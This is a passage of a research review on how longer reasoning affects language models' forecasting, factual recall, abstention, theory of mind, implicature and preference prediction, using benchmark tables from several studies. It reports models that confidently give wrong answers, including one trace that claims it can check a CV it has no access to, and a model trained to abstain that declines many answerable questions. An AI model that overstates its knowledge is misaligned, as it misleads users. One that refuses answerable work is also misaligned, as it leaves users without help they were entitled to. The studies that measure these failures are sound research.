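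Following a fixed procedure can replace some of the reasoning. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved in May 2026. The model's forecasts were much worse at low effort when it simply reasoned and searched, but they depended much less on effort when a fixed procedure broke each forecast into parts. With the procedure, the model also needed far fewer searches at medium and high effort. The structured forecasts had better Brier scores than the market's probabilities, though 90 questions is a small sample.

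Models working alone did less well in a much larger test. On 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best single model had a Brier score of 0.095, compared with 0.076 for an outside forecast that the researchers had adjusted for calibration. Combining several models lowered the score only to 0.087. But combining the models with the outside forecast, using weights that varied by question, gave a score of 0.073, slightly better than the outside forecast alone. The models' forecasts therefore contained some useful information that the outside forecast lacked, even though they were less accurate on their own.

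## Recalling facts and declining to answer

When a model's answer is uncertain, it can state low confidence or decline to answer, which is called abstention. Abstaining is usually better when the model cannot recall a fact or the question has no answer. Extended reasoning can change both how often a model abstains and how many facts it recalls, and a single accuracy score does not separate the two effects.

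### Right, wrong and declined

Suppose a model gets 100 factual questions. With short reasoning it attempts 60 of them, and with long reasoning it attempts 90.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Declined | 40 | 10 |
| Right, as a share of attempts | 67% | 56% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right | 33% | 80% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 10 |

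Accuracy rises by ten points, but the number of wrong answers doubles. If the model kept its original 60 answers, 10 of its 30 new answers were right and 20 were wrong.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs $c$, short reasoning earns $40 - 20c$ and long reasoning earns $50 - 40c$, so long reasoning is better only if $c$ is below 0.5. In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth giving when

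$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Most tests set $c$, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so a guess never loses points. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Researchers also define "hallucination rate" in different ways. Some divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions, which gives a rise from 20% to 40% here. Others divide it by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined to answer, which gives a rise from 33% to 80%.

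### Longer reasoning on closed-book questions

The main study of recall is Zhao, Hooi and Ng's *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025). They gave 14 reasoning models, without search access, three sets of factual questions: SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, whose questions require linking several facts. They lengthened the reasoning with an effort setting or a token budget. For the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped reasoning.

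Accuracy mostly stayed level. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy on any of the three sets. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but did not improve further at high effort. Gemini 2.5 improved as its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because 256 tokens were too few for it to finish reasoning.

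The share of wrong answers changed much more. These are the changes on SimpleQA, as a share of all questions:

| Model | Change with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 points |
| o3-mini | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 points |

Grok-3 mini also gave fewer wrong answers on FACTS Parametric (by 8.0 points) and FRAMES (by 1.7 points).

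To explain these changes, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at one reasoning level but not at another. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors came from questions it had declined at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined in 93.1% of cases and gave the right answer in the rest. Longer reasoning therefore increased gpt-oss-20b's errors and reduced Grok-3 mini's, in both cases mainly by changing whether the model attempted an answer.

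The researchers told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which had declined over 80% of the questions under it. GPT-5 mini therefore had no instruction to decline in the runs where its errors rose. The results for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b are more worrying for users, because these models attempted more questions at high effort despite having the instruction.

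The share of questions a model gets wrong is the share it attempts multiplied by its error rate on those attempts, so attempting more questions need not mean more errors if the new answers are usually right. But if a model knows the answers to at most half the questions and cannot look anything up, answering 90% of them means it must get at least 40% of all the questions wrong, however long it reasons.

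Some traces also show how a guess can turn into an answer. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b reasoned about when a researcher had received an honour, then declined to answer. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005" and that it could check the person's CV, which it had no way to do. It later wrote that it was fairly sure, but the date was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues see this as a form of confirmation bias. They note that the final wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort but 17.2% at high effort. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the answer appeared after roughly three times as many tokens, and the percentages don't show that the model settled on it sooner. Zhao and colleagues also observed that the wrong answer kept recurring afterwards, which is better evidence that the model was reinforcing its guess.

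GPT-5 mini benefited from longer reasoning when it had a search tool. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find information, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, increasing its reasoning tokens nearly twentyfold left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

### Effort settings on a larger test

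A larger test shows clearer gains in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the company, which tests models independently, lists several of them at more than one reasoning setting. These are results from early 2026:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.1% (minimal) | 40.7% (high) | 12.6 points |
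| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% (low) | 55.9% (high) | 8.8 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 18.2% (minimal) | 24.0% (high) | 5.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.7% (off) | 45.7% (on) | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.2% (off) | 46.4% (max) | 1.2 points |

With 6,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of just over one point, so most of these gains are not due to chance. Extra reasoning can therefore help a model give correct answers it would otherwise miss. Some of the gain may come from the model attempting more questions, since even poor guesses are sometimes right.

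GPT-5's accuracy rose by 9.4 points from minimal to low effort, but by only 3.2 points from low to high. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that their flat results apply to extending reasoning, and that turning reasoning on can still help.

Newer models score almost the same at their top effort settings. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5's accuracy was 56% at high effort and 57% at "xhigh". On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67% at "xhigh" and 68% at "max". GPT-6 Astra's net score, which subtracts a penalty for wrong answers, was 44 at high effort and 43 at "xhigh".

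Newer training can change how often a model declines to answer at the same reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer to 92% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate. On the revised test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to 4% of such questions at high effort. A model can therefore reason at length and still decline most of the questions it cannot answer.

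### Correct answers that reasoning overturns

A small gain in average accuracy can hide larger changes on individual questions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared answers from the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On TriviaQA, they found:

| Model size | Right without reasoning | Fixed by reasoning | Overturned by reasoning | Right with reasoning |
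|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 31.6% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 65.1% |

All the figures are shares of the whole question set. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one on 7.5% of questions, which is one in seven of those it got right without reasoning. Overall, reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled.

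Reasoning may not have caused every overturned answer, since two sampled runs in the same mode can also differ. But the traces in which the model lost a correct answer often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused", which suggests that reconsidering caused some of the losses. The model could give the right answer directly, so it did not simply lack the fact.

Wang and colleagues used this comparison to train models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reasoning trace earns credit if it does better than other traces for the same question. They added direct answers to the same group, so a trace that reached a wrong answer lost credit when the direct answers were right. This made the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models more reliable across six sets of factual questions and preserved their mathematical ability.

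### Questions about things that do not exist

When a question concerns an invented person or term, the model has no fact to recall and should say so. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 such concepts, including "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Polish Amarante municipal election", by recombining parts of real names. They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether the remaining concepts existed, what they meant, and when and where they originated.

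The reasoning models hallucinated more than most of the others. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave a meaning for 67.0% of the invented terms in one subset, compared with 10.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. But Gemma 3 12B, which the study does not class as a reasoning model, did so for 87.3%. These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence that reasoning affects hallucination.

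OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B made fewer errors with more reasoning. When Jung and Gonen asked where invented terms came from, the model supplied an answer 72.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 43.9% at medium. When they asked directly whether the terms existed, it wrongly accepted them only 4.1% of the time at low effort and 2.4% at medium. The model could often recognise an invented term, but was much less likely to challenge one when the question assumed it existed.

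The same model's errors on SimpleQA rose by 25 points in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The results may differ partly because SimpleQA questions are about real people and events, for which a longer search of memory can turn up plausible candidates, while a search for an invented term may turn up nothing. The studies also covered different effort ranges, low to high on SimpleQA and low to medium here.

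Truncation may also explain some of the improvement, because GPT-OSS-20B often ran out of tokens at medium effort, and Jung and Gonen counted only the runs that finished.

### Questions without enough information

Other questions concern real things but still have no definite answer. Someone may ask how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating its weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 sets of questions containing more than 35,000 that models should not answer definitively. They cover six situations:

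- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background information is incomplete
- the user's intention is unclear

Abstention here includes saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, pointing out a false premise and expressing uncertainty. The main measure, recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

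The best-known result is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. This rules out differences in the original model but does not separate the effect of training from that of writing a longer trace.

The reasoning models abstained less often even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training usually emphasises. The test problems were ordinary ones with the background removed, leaving only the final question, and the models often invented the missing details.

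The open Tülu 3 models help separate the effect of training from that of reasoning length, because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models mostly got better at abstaining during the earlier stages, then got worse after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This fits the idea that rewarding checkable answers discourages a model from declining to answer.

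In the other experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With a higher limit, the model answered more of the answerable problems correctly, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. The DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. The evidence that longer reasoning alone reduces abstention is therefore weaker than the evidence that training does.

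A system prompt describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. Models can therefore decline more appropriately than they do by default.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

The reasoning traces in AbstentionBench expressed more doubt than the final answers. But when the judge read the traces too, it mistook more attempts at answerable questions for abstentions, especially with s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. General hesitation is therefore a poor sign that a question has no answer.

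Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, looked for something more specific. One of their problems asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. It does not give the original rate. If that rate is $r$ dollars a minute, the price is

$$16r + 20 \times 0.20 = 16r + 4,$$

so no single figure is correct. A model's trace may state that the rate is missing, then assume a value and calculate an exact price.

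To measure this, a language model read each trace without the final answer and judged whether it explicitly identified missing information or a similar fault. Qwen3-4B identified such a fault in nearly four in five unanswerable questions but still answered 42.7% of those. These cases were about a third of all the unanswerable questions and more than half of the model's failures on them.

Li and Gu then trained the model on the payphone problem alone. A frozen copy of the model, the "teacher", received a two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain. The "student" did not. The student wrote its own responses $y$ to the problem $x$, and training made its choice of each next token more like the teacher's, by reducing

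$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid \text{instruction}, x, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two sets of token probabilities. Training took ten updates, each using 32 responses, and did not require anyone to label the problem as unanswerable. The researchers tested the result on 744 other questions in mathematics, history and science:

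| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Training on one problem led the model to decline about 158 more unanswerable questions and to answer about 12 fewer of the other questions correctly. The share of cases in which it identified a fault but answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. Its traces on unanswerable questions became less than half as long.

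The improvement in abstention depended on the missing information, since it disappeared when Li and Gu restored the sentence giving the original rate and trained on that version. It also depended on the choice of example. Two complicated problems on which the teacher barely differed from the student produced almost no gain.

The training did not make the model better at detecting unanswerable questions. A simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activations could distinguish them from answerable ones about equally well before and after the training. This suggests that the training changed how the model used a signal it already had.

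The experiments cover only Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the smallest did better with an instruction in its prompt than with the training. The method also needs a teacher model that already declines when told to, so it may do little for false memories, where the model has no sign that anything is wrong.

### The cost of training a model to decline

Missing knowledge is harder to detect than a missing sentence in a problem. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Of these, 700 were answerable from an older copy of the game's wiki, and 300 were about features that the wiki documented only later, such as how much protection copper horse armour provides.

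Thirteen of the models could run with reasoning on or off. Without access to the wiki, turning reasoning on significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them, by 14 points on average, and significantly increased it in none. Many responses changed from admitting ignorance to denying that the item existed. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as a failure, because the developers may have added the item after the model was trained. The finding changes if denials count as abstentions.

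Giving models five passages from the older wiki raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% across all models and settings, probably because related pages that omitted the item made it easier to notice that the information was missing. When models could request up to two more rounds of passages, the average fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely rose. More searching had reduced errors on BrowseComp-Plus, where the answers could be found. The answers to these 300 questions could not be found, and additional passages gave models more related material to construct an answer from.

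Thakur and colleagues also tested three models trained to abstain. Trust-Align 3B correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it started from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, declining many that other models answered correctly. All three models were on or near the best trade-off other models had achieved between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, so the training made them more cautious without clearly improving their ability to tell which questions they could answer.

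*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that models can be compared fairly only when they answer the same share of questions. Each model trained to abstain has its own answer rate, so a low hallucination rate may only mean that the model attempts fewer questions. The paper proposes adding a separate confidence estimator to an ordinary model, which lets an operator choose how many answers to withhold.

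The same control would make studies of reasoning length easier to interpret. In the 100-question example, the long-reasoning model could withhold its 30 least confident answers, leaving both settings with 60 attempts. If 45 of its remaining answers were right, longer reasoning would have improved the model's recall or its estimates of which answers were right. If only 40 were right, the ten-point gain in accuracy would have come entirely from attempting more questions.

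## Inferring what other people believe and intend

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others know, believe, want, feel or intend. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task, such as this one retold in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025). Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The test asks where Sally will look for it when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because she did not see Anne move the marble.

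Beliefs about beliefs make the task harder. Suppose Mia, Noor and Omar are in a kitchen with a cake in the cupboard. Mia leaves. Noor moves the cake to the fridge and leaves. Omar then moves it to the oven.

| Order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Where is the cake? | Oven |
| First | Where does Noor think it is? | Fridge |
| Second | Where does Omar think Noor thinks it is? | Fridge |
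| Third | Where does Omar think Noor thinks Mia thinks it is? | Cupboard |

If nobody lies, peeks or talks to the others, the answer to each belief question is wherever the cake was when the people named were last in the room together. Finding the answer only requires keeping track of where the cake was and who was in the room, so written steps should help, as they do with calculation.

Other social questions have no such procedure. In one story from ToMBench, a broad test of social understanding, a manager who supports an employee reads the employee's review form, then looks up and nods as the employee walks past. According to the answer key, the nod signals a good evaluation, and it is wrong to answer that the manager is saying hello. Longer reasoning can produce more explanations for the nod, but the story has little evidence for choosing between them.

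### Nine models on three tests

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on ToMBench, HiToM and ToMATO. HiToM has nested questions like those about the cake, up to the fourth order, and some of its characters deceive others. ToMATO's questions are about what the speakers in a conversation think and feel, and what each believes about the other.

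| Without → with reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7% → 54.7% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

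Reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, and results on HiToM were mixed. Only the two Qwen3 rows compare the same model with and without reasoning.

On ToMBench, the effect of reasoning depended on the type of question. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions about beliefs by 17.7 points, but its scores on desires, emotions and intentions by less than 3 points each. Qwen3-32B gained 2.6 points on beliefs and 4.8 on emotions, lost 3.9 on desires and stayed level on intentions.

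The most striking losses were on HiToM, where R1 answered 19.6% of fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for DeepSeek-V3. When Gong and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from lowest to highest, its HiToM score fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, while its scores on the other two tests barely changed. They call this failure "slow thinking collapse" and suggest that long reasoning about other minds adds noise and overwrites correct first impressions.

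### Did the models run out of room?

A simpler possible explanation is that many of R1's wrong responses on HiToM were cut off before giving an answer. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens on every model that allowed it, which is about 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English at a typical four to four and a half characters per token. R1's wrong responses cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. This clustering suggests a limit, because response lengths usually tail off gradually.

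The other experiments also fit this explanation. In one, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%. This would produce answers in runs that would otherwise have ended without one. The best limit for Qwen3-32B on HiToM was 2,000 tokens, just below the overall maximum. In another experiment, they interrupted the reasoning when a model was about to write "wait" for the third time. This raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score from 57.1% to 70.1% on HiToM, where traces were longest, but made almost no difference on ToMBench.

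Truncation could also account for o3's decline, since hidden reasoning uses more of the limit at higher effort. It would explain the whole decline only if at least 14.5% of the high-effort runs ended without an answer. That is plausible, given that the limit was less than a tenth of what OpenAI recommends.

Gong and colleagues do not report how many responses were unfinished or how they scored those responses, and their appendix does not discuss truncation. The limit may not have applied to every model. Truncation therefore probably explains part of the collapse, but this is not established. Counting the unfinished responses, or repeating the test with a much higher limit, would show whether it does.

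If truncation was the main cause, reasoning helps with nested beliefs. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% with limited reasoning, almost 15 points higher than with no reasoning. Even under the ordinary limit, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on third-order questions from 37.9% to 57.9%. At its lowest effort, o3 scored 23 points higher than GPT-4o. Very high effort may still reduce accuracy, but the experiment can't separate that effect from truncation.

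Short chains of thought also helped the non-reasoning models. When Gong and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3% on HiToM and Qwen3-32B rose from 52.5% to 64.7%. Both models had higher baseline scores in the main comparison, and measured from those, the gains would be about 3 and 6 points.

Removing the multiple-choice options also had a large effect. On HiToM, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's score with reasoning rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B's score without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues found traces in which the models went through the options looking for a reason to pick one, instead of following the story. This is good evidence that options change how the models reason. But the printed HiToM questions have fifteen options each, and a model that considers them all writes more, so removing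 them may also have prevented truncation.

The researchers then hid the options until the model had finished reasoning. This helped on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench. The model can answer a question about a cake without seeing the options because there is only one answer. But a question about a nod has many reasonable answers, so the model may settle on one that is not among the options.

Truncation is a less convincing explanation for the losses on ToMATO, where long wrong answers were less common. Interrupting the reasoning at the third "wait" raised Qwen3-8B's score from 64.8% to 70.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 71.4% to 72.4%. Both models still scored slightly lower than they did without reasoning, so reasoning at best made no difference on these conversations. Most of Qwen3-8B's original loss was on second-order questions, such as what one speaker thinks the other intends.

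### When an unchanged average hides a large change

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) ran o3-mini at three effort levels on reworded stories like Sally's. In some stories, the person misses the object being moved and has a false belief about where it is, while in others the person knows where it is.

| o3-mini's effort | All questions | False belief | True belief |
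|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.0% | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| Medium | 64.5% | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| High | 64.0% | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The average score stayed roughly flat, but the model's answers changed a great deal. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became much more likely to conclude that the person was mistaken, whether or not they were. A model that always assumed a false belief would score 100% in the false-belief column and 0% in the other. A test containing only false-belief stories would have shown a 37-point gain without revealing this tendency.

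GPT-4o changed in the same direction when Kim and colleagues prompted it to reason. Its score rose from 38.5% to 76.0% on false beliefs and fell from 80.5% to 58.0% on true ones. But o1, a larger reasoning model, improved on true beliefs from 37.0% at low effort to 49.0% at high effort, and its score on false ones changed little. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always produce the bias.

In another test, models read about someone searching a home and had to infer either what the person believed or what they were looking for. Higher reasoning effort raised o3-mini's score on beliefs from 71.6% to 97.1%, but its score on goals only from 37.8% to 44.9%. o1 was also much better at inferring beliefs than goals, but effort made little difference to either score. Goals are harder to infer because the same search can fit several of them.

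The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Kim and colleagues' thought-tracing procedure breaks a story into events and has the model infer what a character perceived at each one. The model then keeps four guesses about the character's thoughts, giving more weight to those that best explain the character's actions. With this procedure, GPT-4o scored 76.0% on the reworded stories, outperforming o1 at high effort while producing a shorter trace. Removing the perception step lowered GPT-4o's score by 16.2 points, which suggests that its ordinary reasoning often failed to track who had seen what.

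### Familiar stories and private knowledge

Success on a classic false-belief story is weak evidence that a model can infer beliefs, because such stories and their answers are all over the internet and probably in the training data (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote new variations of these stories and also used established tests of lies, sarcasm and nested beliefs. They ran one Claude model with its thinking on and off.

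On the established tests, Claude's scores were close to perfect both with and without thinking. On the fourteen altered questions, it earned 71% of the available points with thinking and 50% without. In one of these questions, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it wrote that Jake had packed the box himself and corrected its answer.

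Both versions scored zero on the same four questions. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it on returning. Even with thinking on, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. As with the altered birthday puzzle, reasoning did not stop the model from applying a famous problem's solution where it did not fit.

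De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of social understanding. The shoe-box case fits this view. Fourteen questions are too few to measure the size of the benefit, but the comparison uses a single model, unlike most of Gong and colleagues' pairs.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) provides better-known evidence against reasoning models. In the word game Decrypto, Alice and her partner Bob share four secret keywords that an eavesdropper, Eve, does not know. Alice gives hints that Bob must decode, while Eve tries to intercept the message.

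Lupu and colleagues tested whether models playing Alice could predict Eve's guess. Eve intercepted about 52% of messages, but most models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, predicted an interception almost every time. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only choose at random among 24 possible codes. Only the older Llama 3.1-70B recognised that Eve had to guess at random on that turn. It was also slightly better than the reasoning models at recognising that Eve, or another eavesdropper, could not have known the keywords before seeing them.

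These results show that reasoning models can confuse their own knowledge with someone else's, but not that reasoning caused the confusion, because Llama and Claude are different models. Claude 3.7 with thinking was also the best model at decoding hints from human players, but it won only about 17% of those games, while human teams won 40%.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested the same weakness by varying the prompt. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and must choose the same word from a list without communicating. For a baker and a chemist, the list might be "bread", "beaker", "mixture" and "house". If both know both professions, the natural choice is "mixture", which relates to both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should choose "beaker". If neither knows the other's profession, the safest choice is "house", because it does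 not depend on private knowledge.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly almost every time in the first two situations, whatever the prompt. In the third, it struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Explicit reasoning improved coordination only in the most capable models. Weaker ones often reasoned about what the other player knew but got it wrong. The researchers ran only ten games for each combination of prompt and situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a reasoning model, so asking it for a direct answer may not have stopped it from reasoning first.

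### What speakers mean by "some" and "or"

People also infer beliefs from what others leave unsaid. If a colleague says that some of the tests failed, most listeners conclude that not all of them did, even though the sentence would still be literally true if every test had failed. Linguists call such an unstated conclusion an implicature.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, measured how reasoning affects the ordinary readings of "some" as "some but not all" and "or" as "one or the other but not both" in 40 open models and seven closed ones. In 30 of the open models, reasoning made at least one of these readings significantly less common. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B chose the ordinary reading of "some" 28.2 points less often, and Qwen3-32B chose it 51.3 points less often. GPT-5 chose it 20.6 points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort.

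In Qwen3-8B, a short chain of thought made the ordinary reading of "some" more common, and further reasoning about strict logic then almost eliminated it. Compared with no reasoning, the model chose the ordinary reading 37.2 percentage points more often when the researchers stopped it after 128 tokens, and 21.8 points less often when they stopped it after 1,024. When they instead cut complete traces at different points and forced an answer, the model chose that reading in 35.8% of cases with an empty trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end.

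Whether this counts as a negative return depends on the purpose. A literal reading is right for a logic exam but may mislead someone who wants to know what a colleague meant. Kou and colleagues mostly asked the models what the speaker meant, and by that standard they got worse.

The same models often got better at interpreting hints that depend on context. In one test, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on indirect answers and 10.7 points on figurative language. If someone asks whether you left fingerprints and you reply that you wore gloves, the listener has to connect gloves with fingerprints, and writing down that step can help. The gain on social intent in *BrainBench* is consistent with this.

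Some newer models do not follow the pattern. Reasoning raised the rate at which the two DeepSeek-V4 models chose the ordinary reading of "some" by 8.9 and 16.9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also chose it more often in a yes/no format, but slightly less often when it had three options. Training may therefore matter more than the length of the trace. In the OLMo-3 family, the rate of choosing the ordinary reading without reasoning fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after training on reasoning traces.

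Models still struggle to recognise hints in natural conversation. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) used remarks from recorded telephone calls, such as "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the speakers play near home. People recognised 78% of these hints. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has no reasoning training, recognised 60%. The other leading models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning, did worse than chance. The set has only 50 such remarks, and the researchers scored people by a different rule, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Reasoning may help more when a speaker later withdraws a hint. Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model at noticing this in natural conversation, at 84%, compared with 92% for people.

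### Which social inferences gain little

The evidence that more reasoning makes models worse is strongest for everyday readings of "some" and "or", because Kou and colleagues changed only the amount of reasoning and found worse performance in most of the open models and in GPT-5. More reasoning mostly seems to make little difference when models infer desires and intentions, or what speakers in ToMATO's conversations think and feel, though that evidence comes mainly from Qwen3 models. These questions often have several defensible answers, which also makes it hard to train a model on them with automatic rewards.

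Extended reasoning can help models infer nested beliefs. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models on theory-of-mind questions after removing those that a model could answer from superficial clues. Reinforcement learning worked better when the models reasoned before answering, including on higher-order beliefs. This suggests that the losses on HiToM come from the test conditions or how the models tend to reason, rather than from a limit on what reasoning can do.

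The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-27B. None of the studies ran GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 at several effort levels, so it is unknown whether longer reasoning still does not improve inferences about desires and intentions in the strongest models of late 2026. A useful test would include true beliefs as well as false ones, set an output limit that leaves ample room for the answer, and use human judgements that show how much people agree with each other.

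## Predicting what people prefer

A question about what someone believes usually has one right answer, but a question about what people like may have a different answer for each person. Preference prediction means predicting what a person or a group would choose or judge better. It includes at least four tasks:

- judging which of two answers is better
- predicting how a group's opinions divide
- predicting one person's taste
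- writing something that people will like

Reasoning has clearly helped models judge answers, especially when one answer contains an error they can find. Results from 2024 to 2026 on the other three tasks are mostly flat or mixed, and reasoning sometimes worsens predictions by making them too confident or too rational.

### A correct guess with the wrong spread

Suppose five people read an online remark and three call it offensive. The best single label is "offensive". A model that predicts all five will call it offensive gets that label right but is wrong about two of the five people.

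| Predicted share who call it offensive | Majority label | Distance from the true 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Right | 40 points |
| 55% | Right | 5 points |
| 45% | Wrong | 15 points |

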